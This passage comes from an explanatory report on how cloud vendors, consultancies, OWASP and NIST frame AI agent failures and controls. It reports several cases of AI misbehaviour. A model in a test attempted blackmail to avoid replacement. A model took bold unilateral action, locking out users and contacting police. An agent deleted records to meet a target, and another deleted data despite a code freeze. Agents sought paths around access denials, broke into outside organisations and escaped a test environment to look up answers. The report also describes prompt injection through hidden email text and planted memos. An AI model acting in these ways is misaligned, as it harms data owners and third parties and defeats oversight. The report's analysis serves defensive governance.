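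AWS's security team argues elsewhere that customers should not rely on a model to behave well, because it can be told to respect limits but "has no reliable mechanism to enforce them". The team recommends fixed controls outside the agent that every action must pass through. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) quotes similar advice from an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives, which warns that agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". AWS therefore accepts that models can cause failures, but its remedy is still mainly access control. It tells public-sector customers that existing cloud security controls "map directly" to agents, a position that benefits both the customers who already use those controls and AWS, which sells them.

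### What developers disclose about their models

These charts don't show how a particular model misbehaves. Customers can look for that in system cards, the test reports that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish when they release a model.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an assistant at a real company would do this.

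Another result in the card was more useful to businesses in practice. When testers gave the model command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic advised customers to be careful with instructions that invite bold action in ethically doubtful situations.

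Here the developer describes the misbehaviour and gives customers a way to control it through the wording of their instructions. This is more specific than anything in the three cloud providers' schemes, but it helps only customers who read a long technical document about the exact model they use, and who read the next one when the vendor changes the model. None of the five sources Microsoft recommends beside its responsibility chart is a system card.

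In its disclosure for people who build agents on its platform, Microsoft tells them to take particular care where actions are irreversible or highly consequential, and gives insurance as one example. It also makes them responsible for meeting all laws and safety standards that apply to their agents. But such a general warning does not tell an insurer what the model is likely to do.

### What each side can see

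Vendors have an interest in this division. When a failure falls on the customer's side, the vendor pays less in refunds, suffers less damage to its reputation, and may also be able to sell the customer a safeguard. Microsoft offers Guardrails, and Google Cloud suggests using its Gemini model to guard other models.

Courts may not accept a vendor's division of responsibility. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. That case concerned statements Google made to the public, so it does not settle who is liable when a business customer's agent deletes a file. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law on agents still has gaps, especially for model developers.

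But customers know things that vendors cannot. Only the insurer knows that Hartley has an open claim, and only the shop knows that its limit is 30 days. A developer can't tell from a request to delete a folder whether the folder is rubbish or the only copy of a company's accounts, and a model trained to refuse every deletion would be useless for tidying records. The customer also sets the permissions. So the providers are right to make customers responsible for access, which a developer would manage badly.

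This argument covers permissions and the task, but not the model's tendencies, which the developer can observe much more easily. Suppose a model makes an unjustified deletion once in 20,000 tasks. An insurer that gives its agent 5,000 tasks a year would see one every four years on average, and would probably blame a clerk. If 1,000 similar companies used the same model, there would be about 250 deletions a year. By the rule of thumb from the Kiro case, ruling out a rate above one in 20,000 takes 60,000 test runs without a deletion, which a developer can run far more easily than an insurer can.

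The developer would not see those 250 deletions automatically, though, because they happen in its customers' databases and the customers own the records. Each company would have to report its one odd case. Google's three controls for agents and AWS's six areas both include logging, but neither company asks customers to send the record of a failure to the model's developer.

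## Consultancy playbooks: treating the AI agent as an employee

Cloud and model vendors leave their customers with a long list of duties, and many companies look for outside help with them. Management consultancies, the Big Four accounting firms and technology research firms all publish playbooks, or step-by-step guides for managers, on using AI agents safely. Several compare an agent to an employee. The comparison gives managers a familiar set of precautions, but it depends on assumptions about people that don't always hold for software.

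### Why agents fail, according to the playbooks

McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* (October 2025) calls AI agents "digital insiders" because they work inside a company's systems with some degree of authority. It says that, like human insiders, they can do harm "unintentionally, through poor alignment, or deliberately if they become compromised".

Security teams often sort human insiders into the careless, the malicious and the compromised. A careless employee leaves a laptop on a train, a malicious one steals the customer list after missing a promotion, and a compromised one has lost a password to a criminal who now logs in under the employee's name. McKinsey allows for the careless and the compromised, but not for a malicious insider acting alone. A model that misbehaved on its own would have to count as poorly aligned, and McKinsey treats poor alignment as a source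 of accidents.

KPMG's *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025) names misalignment as a key emerging risk and defines it as a system's actions diverging from what a person intended. It says this can undermine reliability, "especially when objectives are not clearly defined or oversight is lacking". Both conditions are failings of the company that uses the agent. They explain many cases, such as the clerk's vague request to remove "the old Hartley record". But the insurer had given its agent a clear rule about open claims, and the agent still deleted a file to reach its target.

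Other firms blame failures on giving agents the wrong amount of freedom. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that too much autonomy creates "unmanaged risk", though an agent with too little access is not much use. Gartner (2026) describes two common mistakes: restricting simple agents so tightly that staff build unapproved ones, and giving highly autonomous agents too much freedom.

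*The AEGIS Framework*, a guide from the technology research firm Forrester, gives the fullest account of how an agent might go wrong by itself. Forrester writes that when agents meet an obstacle, such as missing credentials or denied access to data, they "will attempt alternative paths to achieve their objective". It warns that, without constraints, an agent may use resources it shouldn't or give itself more privileges. In its example, an agent meant to make efficient use of cloud computers reassigns processors without approval and disrupts critical work.

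The table sorts the firms' lists of risks by the closest of the five explanations.

| Explanation | McKinsey's five risk drivers | KPMG's six risk areas | Forrester's six reasons for a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error | None | People trust agents too much | None |
| Misconfiguration | None | None | None |
| Attack | A compromised agent obtains patient records; a criminal forges an agent's identity | Security; data privacy | More ways in for attackers; manipulation of an agent's goals |
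| Model error | Debt recorded as income; mislabelled trial results; needless sharing of customer data | Bias; small errors that spread between agents | One wrong assumption that spreads between agents |
| Model misbehaviour | None | Misalignment | Alternative paths to an objective |
| No particular cause | None | None | Agents that multiply too fast to oversee; reasoning that is hard to reconstruct |

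None of the three firms lists misconfiguration as a separate risk, though all three recommend limits on access. They treat it as a background condition that lets other failures happen. This approach makes sense in a guide for managers, who can change their own company's arrangements but not the model, but it also attributes almost every failure to the company's neglect. The software company AgilePoint, which gives away a Gartner report to promote its products, relays a prediction that 80 percent of unauthorised agent transactions will stem from "internal policy failures". Its examples of such failures include "misaligned agent behavior".

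### Harm without an attacker

McKinsey is inconsistent about whether an agent can do deliberate harm without an outsider's help. Its example of a malicious agent is a "compromised scheduling agent" in a healthcare system that gets patient records by passing off its request as a doctor's. But in a chart in the print edition, McKinsey (2025) defines the same risk as agents that "expand decision scope or delegate tasks beyond intent", which requires no attacker. Another box in the chart reads "System drift/misbehavior". In the last of its nine questions for managers, McKinsey advises companies to rehearse worst cases, including agents that "are intentionally malicious". McKinsey therefore includes deliberate harm by uncompromised agents in its emergency planning but omits it from its explanation of why agents fail.

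KPMG's security section is mostly about "bad actors" who manipulate agents, but one of its controls is to make sure that agents cannot interfere with their off switch, which would be sensible even without an attacker. PwC lists agents that combine tools to gain access "beyond their approved scope", but it doesn't mention an attacker or suggest any other cause.

Forrester describes an agent that keeps retrying a request the system has refused. It tells security staff to determine whether this "indicates a malfunction, incomplete training, or manipulation". These choices omit Forrester's own explanation, that agents look for ways around obstacles. Forrester came closer to that explanation in May 2026, when six national cybersecurity agencies published guidance that named misalignment and deceptive outputs as risks. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance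 Operationalized By AEGIS* says the firm's controls help security teams evaluate an agent's behaviour before and during deployment.

Rich Isenberg, who helped write the playbook, also went further in *Trust in the age of agents*, a McKinsey podcast from March 2026. As an example of risky behaviour, Isenberg described Anthropic's blackmail test, in which no outsider manipulated the model. Isenberg also said leaders should ask whether an agent behaves consistently "in edge cases or under stress", a fair description of behaviour testing. But Isenberg's five questions for boards leave out such testing. They cover the inventory of agents, the tiers of autonomy, identity and access, the ability to reconstruct decisions, and a rollback plan, so a company could answer all five well without knowing whether its agent would attempt blackmail.

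### What managers gain from the comparison

PwC wants each agent to have its own verified identity, as an employee does, and credentials that expire. If Kiro's identity had been separate from that of the engineer whose permissions it shared, an administrator could have limited the agent without limiting the engineer.

PwC weakens this advice by adding that an agent's access should match the seniority of the employee it serves. A senior engineer's agent could then get the kind of broad role that Amazon blamed for the outage. PwC also says that permissions should fit the task, and applying that rule strictly would prevent this.

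Deloitte takes the comparison further in its advice on managing a "silicon-based workforce". During onboarding, an agent learns the company's data and procedures, and its human supervisor gets training too. Performance management means using tamper-proof logs to prove what an agent did, why, and on whose authority. Agents also need retraining, redeployment and eventually retirement. In the podcast, Isenberg said that each agent needs an owner and that agents are "sometimes fired".

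The consultancies' best argument for the comparison is that boards act on ideas they already understand. Few directors can judge a test of a language model, but all of them know not to let a new employee sign large contracts unsupervised. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a paper for boards, describes an agent as a "digital employee" and the board's job as "governing authority". It suggests asking what each system may decide, who supervises it, and whether anyone has tested shutting it down. Directors can put these questions to management at their next meeting, which they could hardly do with NIST's 212 suggested actions.

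The comparison can also protect the person nearest the failure from unfair blame. KPMG tells directors that management and the board remain responsible for an agent's decisions. Greenberg reports that Forrester's Paddy Harrington predicts some companies will blame individual employees for breaches caused by agents, when the real cause is "a cascade of failures". An employee with a key to the storeroom can still be at fault for what goes missing, so a manager who thought of Kiro as a colleague would ask about its choice as well as its permissions.

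### Where the comparison misleads

Copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose the insurer has one clerk check another's deletions, and each clerk misses one wrongful deletion in 50. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is

1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500

If two agents running on the same model do the work and both fail on the same records, the second check catches nothing, and one wrongful deletion in 50 gets through. In practice, different instructions would make the agents' mistakes overlap only partly, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between. In Reason's picture, two agents on the same model are slices of cheese with many of their holes in the same places.

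Isenberg also said in the podcast that one poisoning attack could make agents in procurement, cloud operations and a call center all fail if they had learned from the same data. A fault from ordinary training could do the same without an attacker.

Shared faults also make dismissal less useful. A company can replace a dishonest clerk with a different person, but if it shuts down an agent and starts another on the same model with the same instructions, it gets the same tendencies back. To fix the problem, it would have to change the model, the instructions or the task.

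Sanctions don't work the same way on agents either. Many employees follow rules they dislike because they could lose their income or reputation, and an agent has neither. Deloitte accepts that loyalty and motivation don't carry over to agents. Anthropic's blackmail test, in which the model faced replacement, was artificial, but it is a reason not to assume that threatening to replace an agent makes it more careful.

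Forrester's *Introducing AEGIS* admits that cybersecurity has "a long history of blaming the user" and argues that users were easier to deal with than agents. It says that people who meet resistance try a few things, then call the helpdesk or give up, while agents' willpower is "infinite". That is an exaggeration, because a company can limit how many attempts an agent makes. But companies do rely, usually without noticing, on employees getting tired or bored.

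References are also a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Employers ask a candidate's previous manager for an opinion because a person's character changes slowly. An agent's good record at another company comes from different instructions, tools and data. Its behaviour can also change suddenly, and PwC warns that a vendor's model update may alter it without the customer noticing at once. Isenberg said humans are easier to manage because we have an "enormous history of human behavior to rely on".

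Thinking of agents as employees also hides an advantage of agents, which is that they can be tested repeatedly. A company can put an agent through the same temptation a thousand times and erase its memory after each attempt, which no employer can do with a job candidate. The results apply to every copy with the same set-up. The furniture shop could find out in an evening how often its agent gives in to angry customers. Deloitte warns against taking the comparison too literally, but its concern is that human standards could limit what agents achieve.

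### The recommended controls

The playbooks present their controls in a particular order:

- McKinsey asks nine questions. Before a company adopts agents, it should check that its policies cover them (beginning with identity and access), that its risk assessments do too, and that each agent has an owner. Before starting a project, it should have a central register and staff with the right skills. During use, it should secure the exchanges between agents, control who can use them, trace their actions and plan for failures.
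- KPMG lists ten controls: a risk assessment, human approval, limits on scope, visible reasoning, unique identifiers, permanent logs, protection against chain reactions, an off switch, red-teaming and regular evaluation.
- Forrester sets out 16 steps in four phases. Governance takes the first three months, and identity and data security the next three. From month six, the company secures the agents' life cycle, which includes threat modelling and checks on code that agents write. After a year, it restricts what agents may decide and isolates them from one another on the network.

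The table counts these recommendations by their main purpose.

| Type of control | McKinsey | KPMG | Forrester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Human review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour testing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logs, registers and monitoring | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Others, such as risk assessments and shutdown plans | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
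| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Some recommendations serve more than one purpose, so the counts could shift a little. Access controls would still far outnumber behaviour tests, and three is a generous count of those tests. KPMG's red-teaming item begins with blocking manipulative prompts, though it also includes testing agents against the company's ethical principles. KPMG's regular evaluations measure such things as accuracy, safety and fairness. Forrester recommends monitoring agents for invented facts, drift and unusual behaviour.

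PwC's newer guide has a similar balance. Two of its four phases concern access, and the last adds human checkpoints before consequential actions. The guide mentions evaluating agents for drift, but not as part of any phase.

The firms do know about behaviour testing. McKinsey published its playbook in the same journal issue as an article on banks that recommends red-teaming "to simulate misaligned agent behavior". Forrester recommends "purple teaming for agent behaviors", in which attackers and defenders work together, but leaves it out of the 16 steps.

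Starting with access is reasonable, but Forrester's timetable is harder to defend because it leaves "least agency" until after the first year. Least agency limits the decisions an agent may make even where it has access, and it is Forrester's main answer to agents that look for ways around obstacles. Machine-enforced policies begin in the first phase and would cover some of the gap, but only for problems somebody had foreseen.

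### How the playbooks are made and sold

Firms give playbooks away partly to attract clients. KPMG's ends with contact details for six specialists and a note that its audit clients may not be allowed to buy some of the services. KPMG sells those services on a separate page, *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one*. Deloitte reissued its advice on the silicon-based workforce in a document that promotes the business software company Workday and presents Deloitte as the "preferred advisor" to Workday's customers. Informa Connect, a conference organiser, republished the McKinsey playbook by Klein, Lewis and colleagues (2025) with a note that McKinsey's risk practice was a partner of its forthcoming event.

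Forrester charges for its research and for advice on applying it. Security vendors also hand out its AEGIS report to attract customers. Cyera, which sells data security, says in *Forrester's AEGIS Framework* that the research shows why a "data-centric approach is critical". Ping Identity, which sells identity management, promises in *Introducing Forrester’s AEGIS Framework* to explain why traditional identity management falls short. Forrester has since matched its controls to 23 categories of technology, with sample vendors for each. It sensibly tells clients to find the missing control first and check whether they already own a product that provides it.

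Playbooks also borrow from public frameworks. Forrester reports that all 39 AEGIS controls map to both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that a company aligned with AEGIS is aligned with both. Forrester counts 49 references to NIST's framework, which has 72 outcomes, so if each reference is to a single outcome, at least 23 outcomes have no matching control. The most common ISO reference, with 29 appearances, is to the general clause on putting controls into practice. Such mappings save work for companies that already use these frameworks, but they can't supply a category that the frameworks lack.

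*CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) describes a toolkit written by more than 30 chief information security officers, who met weekly to write it, rather than by a firm selling advice. But its publisher, a membership group for security executives, uses it to recruit members.

The playbooks include survey figures that should be read with caution. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and only 21 percent said they had mature governance for agents. That figure is self-reported, and Deloitte sells help with governance.

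McKinsey's playbook makes the more alarming claim that 80 percent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents. A footnote in the print edition cites SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), a Dimensional Research survey of 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees. SailPoint sells software that manages access for people and machines, and it urges companies in its press release (SailPoint, 2025) to govern agents "as strictly as human users".

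The 80 percent figure includes every respondent who did not answer that their agents had "never performed an unintended action", so a single occurrence was enough. The unintended actions on the list include both accessing unintended systems (39 percent) and using the internet (26 percent). The results don't show how often these things happened or why. For example, 23 percent of respondents in SailPoint's chart reported that agents had "revealed access credentials", which could result from an attack, a misconfiguration or a model error, but SailPoint's press release says the agents were "tricked" into it. In March 2026, the host of McKinsey's podcast introduced the 80 percent figure with the words "Our research shows".

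## Security lists: failure as attack or excess permission

SailPoint, a security company, assumed that someone had tricked the agents that revealed credentials. Security teams learn to look for an attacker. They usually describe a danger with a threat model, which combines an asset worth protecting, a weakness that exposes it and an adversary who wants to reach it.

At the insurer, the asset is the customer files, the weakness is that the agent may follow instructions in the emails it reads, and the adversary is whoever sent the email with white text. Once the security team knows what the adversary wants, it can guess the adversary's next move and block it.

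*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a way to trace an incident to its "compromise entry point", the line of code where a program requested data from another service and got malicious data back. After the white-text email, this would show the insurer which request let the hidden instruction in. The method has little to trace without an attacker. When the agent deletes Hartley's file to bring its count of failing records down to zero, none of the data is malicious, so there is no entry point to find.

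A security team could pass such a case to another department as a quality problem, but the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, treats it as a security problem. OWASP's list for applications built on language models defines "Excessive Agency" without requiring an adversary. Its separate list for agents includes an entry on "Rogue Agents", which treats the agent itself as the adversary.

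### Excessive Agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The common triggers it lists are prompt injection and invented facts, which may come from a badly written but harmless prompt or "just a poorly-performing model". Model misbehaviour isn't among the triggers, but the definition is broad enough to include it.

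OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality.** The agent's tools can do more than the job needs. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents but installs an extension that can also change and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** The tool's account reaches too far. An extension that only has to read a database logs in with an account that can also delete from it.
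- **Excessive autonomy.** Nobody checks a high-impact action before it happens, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking.

Under this definition, Amazon could fairly call the engineer's role a root cause of the Kiro outage, because the role had excessive permissions. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the engineers' freedom to skip a second approval was excessive autonomy. But the definition also includes a malfunctioning model, so it doesn't support Amazon's "not AI" claim.

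OWASP lists eight ways to prevent the problem and two ways to limit the damage, which are monitoring and a cap on how many actions an agent can take in a given time. One of the eight would have saved Hartley's file. It is to enforce limits in the system that receives the agent's request instead of letting the model decide what is allowed. The insurer's database could block the deletion of any file with an open claim, regardless of who asked or why.

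OWASP recommends testing the application's code, but none of the ten measures involves testing how the model tends to act. A company could adopt all ten without learning whether its agent is easily fooled or breaks rules to meet targets.

Other organisations often reintroduce an attacker when they summarise the entry. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app makers, describes a model with overly broad permissions that can be "tricked into performing harmful actions". *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) keeps the broader sense and includes "ordinary service failures" among the things that can lead an over-permitted agent to do harm. A developer who knew only Google's summary might filter incoming text carefully but leave the agent's delete permission in place.

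### What the incident records changed

OWASP published a new edition of the language-model list in August 2026, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives the same three causes for Excessive Agency as before.

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on the judgement of security practitioners to rank entries. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each entry's ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

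The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on attacks and errors. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation is mostly model error, and OWASP explains that when a model's answer drives a tool, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

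OWASP says that few successful prompt injections appear in a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rarer than practitioners fear, or if victims seldom noticed them. The voters' jobs may also influence their answers, since people whose work focuses on attackers will probably think of attackers first.

ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, so a rule-breaking agent at an insurance company may never appear in one. This bias makes the records better evidence that security teams underrate model error than evidence about misbehaviour.

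### Rogue Agents

The 2026 edition of OWASP's language-model list covers only models that work as components of an application. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers models that act on their own. The table gives the agentic list's ten entries, based on the definitions in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a newsletter article by a member of the list's review board.

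| Entry | What goes wrong | Does the definition require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change what an agent is trying to do | Yes |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | No |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the trust between agents to gain more access | Yes |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools or models from outside are malicious, or someone has tampered with them | Yes |
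| Unexpected Code Execution | Attackers get an agent to run harmful code | Yes |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Attackers plant false information that the agent later relies on | Yes |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone intercepts or fakes messages between agents | Yes |
| Cascading Failures | One fault, such as an invented fact, spreads from agent to agent | No |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers or "misaligned designs" take advantage of people's trust | No |
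| Rogue Agents | "Malicious or compromised" agents go beyond their function or authorised scope | Unclear |

Tool Misuse fits the insurer's case well. Under OWASP's definition, the agent acts within its privileges, and the examples of harm include deleting valuable data. But *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, uses an example with an attacker. An agent is assigned to clean out old items, and the attacker uses a crafted request to convince it that valid records are old.

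The definition of Rogue Agents is harder to interpret. A compromised agent is one that an outsider has subverted, but a "malicious" agent might be one that somebody built to do harm, or one that became harmful without outside help.

The list's leaders evidently mean the rogue agent entry to include agents that nobody compromised. Their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), associates the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the Replit deletion as the example, where no attacker has come to light. The slides call a rogue agent "misaligned or compromised" and list gradual drift in behaviour as a cause alongside attacks.

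The slides also say that Replit's agent "hallucinated" a maintenance task, which would make the deletion a model error. They leave out the code freeze, which is the best evidence that the deletion was misbehaviour.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, more clearly defines a rogue agent as one that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, whether or not an adversary is operating it. The registry sorts 451 incidents by OWASP's ten entries and assigns at least two entries to 350 of them, which supports the view that one explanation is seldom enough.

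For rogue agents, OWASP recommends governance and logging, zones that keep agents apart, monitoring, and the ability to contain an agent quickly. Most of these measures help once an agent has started to go wrong. The slides list ten measures for the whole set of risks, and two of them address the agent's own conduct. One is monitoring for drift or unexpected use of tools, and the other is regular red-teaming that covers "rogue agent behaviour". The red-teaming amounts to behaviour testing if it includes ordinary tasks with tempting shortcuts as well as attacks.

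The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both of OWASP's ten-item lists with giving security teams categories they can test, but says they are difficult to turn into controls. Cisco was presenting its own, more detailed scheme, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty.

### NIST's security drafts

NIST is also adapting its cybersecurity guidance to AI, separately from its AI Risk Management Framework. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, IR 8596) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Reviewers asked for more about agents.

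At a working session in May 2026, NIST proposed ways to add it. Sample wording in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) would give each agent its own traceable credentials and tightly limited access, as PwC also recommends. The sample also refers to OWASP's controls for limiting "unwanted behavior", which apply with or without an attacker.

The same slides describe a related project on agents' identities. They list "unapproved or unintended actions" among the risks, so NIST's security staff recognise that an agent may do something nobody asked for. The project's five areas of interest are identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions and tracking their data. Work in these areas would help a company find out which agent deleted a file, and might prevent the deletion, but it wouldn't show how often the agent tries to delete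 files.

NIST is also writing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular use. As of May 2026, NIST planned four volumes, the last for agents. It said the controls for AI would be largely similar to those for other software.

For the first volume, on predictive AI, NIST starts with a published list of attacks and picks controls to manage them. If it wrote the volume on agents the same way, the risk assessment would leave out actions that involve no attacker, though many of the controls, such as limits on access, would still restrict those actions. NIST may take a broader view, because it is drawing on more than 500 responses to a request for information about agent security.

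NIST released a new draft list of attacks on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. A month earlier, other US guidance had treated an AI system as a possible source of an incident. NIST (2026) describes the list as a taxonomy "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It sorts attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover an agent that deletes a file to reach its own target, because there is no attacker to classify. That scope is reasonable for a list of attacks, but a company that used it as a full list of possible failures would miss the Replit case.

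### The case for ignoring the cause

Many security specialists would say that the missing explanation doesn't matter much. The 2026 edition of the language-model list advises, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP (2026) that security must assume "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits around it.

No one can make a model completely reliable or immune to prompt injection. But Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. For example, a database set to block a deletion will block it every time.

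A simplified formula shows why the cause can drop out:

expected yearly loss = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄) × *L*

The four probabilities are the yearly chances of a destructive action by a careless clerk, an attacker, a mistaken model and a misbehaving model. *L* is the most damage the agent's access allows. With invented chances of 2, 1, 3 and 1 percent, the total is 7 percent. If the agent can destroy the insurer's whole $10 million database, the expected loss is $700,000 a year.

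If the insurer applies least privilege and lets the agent reach only a queue of 50 files, worth $20,000 each, *L* falls to $1 million and the expected loss to $70,000. If the insurer also keeps backups separate from the agent and practises rollback, and restoring a file costs $500, *L* falls to $25,000 and the expected loss to $1,750. These controls reduce the expected loss by the same proportion even if the manager badly misjudged which of the four causes is most likely.

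This is a strong argument for doing these things first, but the formula treats the probabilities and the limit as independent. A careless clerk who is blocked by a limit gives up, while an attacker looks for a way around it, and Forrester warned that an agent may do the same. A limit that is adequate for clerks can therefore fail against attackers and agents.

### An agent that needs broad access

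The argument is weakest when the job requires wide access. If the insurer wants duplicates removed from the whole database, a queue of 50 files is not enough. Some controls work whatever the cause of the failure. The database can protect files with open claims, and the insurer can cap the agent at 20 deletions a day and keep deleted files recoverable for three months.

None of these rules would stop the agent from deleting a twin that has no open claim. At 20 deletions a day over 250 working days, the agent makes 5,000 a year. If 1 percent are wrong, the insurer loses 50 files a year that it should have kept, even though the agent never exceeds its limit. Rollback can restore them only if somebody notices in time, and it can't undo a sent email or the disclosure of a customer's address.

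Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security vendor, describes a fictional agent called Indexer that reads a company's documents and updates its search index. After reading a planted memo suggesting that rarely opened documents matter less, Indexer gradually starts to rank documents by how much attention they get. Security advisories and audit notes fall so low in the rankings that people no longer see them. Incident responders then miss an active threat, but investigators find no policy violation because Indexer used only approved tools.

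Least privilege would have prevented some of Indexer's drift, because its account could read more than the repositories it was supposed to use. But Indexer had to score documents to do its job, and no permission setting can block bad scores while allowing good ones. The planted memo makes this an attack, though a company could cause the same drift by telling Indexer to maximise clicks.

Snyk also cites a failure that involved neither an attacker nor a language model. In 2012 a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to make trades it hadn't intended, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was authorised, and that permission couldn't be removed because a trading system has to be able to trade. An automatic cap on losses might have helped, whatever the cause, but somebody would have had to decide beforehand what counted as an abnormal loss.

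Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a broader objection. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so no one can approve it in advance, and that restricting an agent also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He would rather detect failures quickly, pinpoint their causes and let the system adapt. That approach would suit Indexer, whose errors accumulated over months. It is much riskier for an agent that can empty a database in seconds, because detection may come too late.

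Snyk recommends saving an agent's working text, memory and recent tool use at the moment of shutdown, because otherwise the company cannot tell drift from compromise or safely put the agent back to work. The company can fix a failure caused by a planted memo by removing the memo and cleaning the agent's memory, but if the agent's target caused the failure, the company has to change the target.

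## The October 2026 US guidance: AI as the source of an incident

A company has to find out whether an outsider interfered before it can choose between cleaning an agent's memory and changing its target. That question is central to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Under this guidance, an incident can begin with an AI system that nobody manipulated or told to do what it did. NIST's 2024 profile, which excluded speculative risks, has no such category.

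The October 2026 guidance comes from NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices under five stages of handling an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which developers test AI models.

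### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

US agencies now call all AI "super intelligence", or "SI", as required by the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order keeps the definition of AI already in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The new term therefore covers systems such as spam filters, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities.

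The change is incomplete. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The new name may also put off some readers of the guidance. The agencies define an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment and acts on its own towards a specified goal, which describes the program that tidies the customer records at the insurance company. But a risk manager there could see "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" on the cover and assume that the guidance is about machines nobody has built yet.

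### The incidents of summer 2026

The guidance followed a series of disclosures by AI developers, which Ortutay recounted in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

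Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had broken into another company, and Google reported that Gemini had broken into three. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it. Australia said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

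Some cases involved no break-in. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI left its test environment to look up answers instead of solving the assigned problem. The insurer's agent similarly deleted a difficult file to lower its count of failing records.

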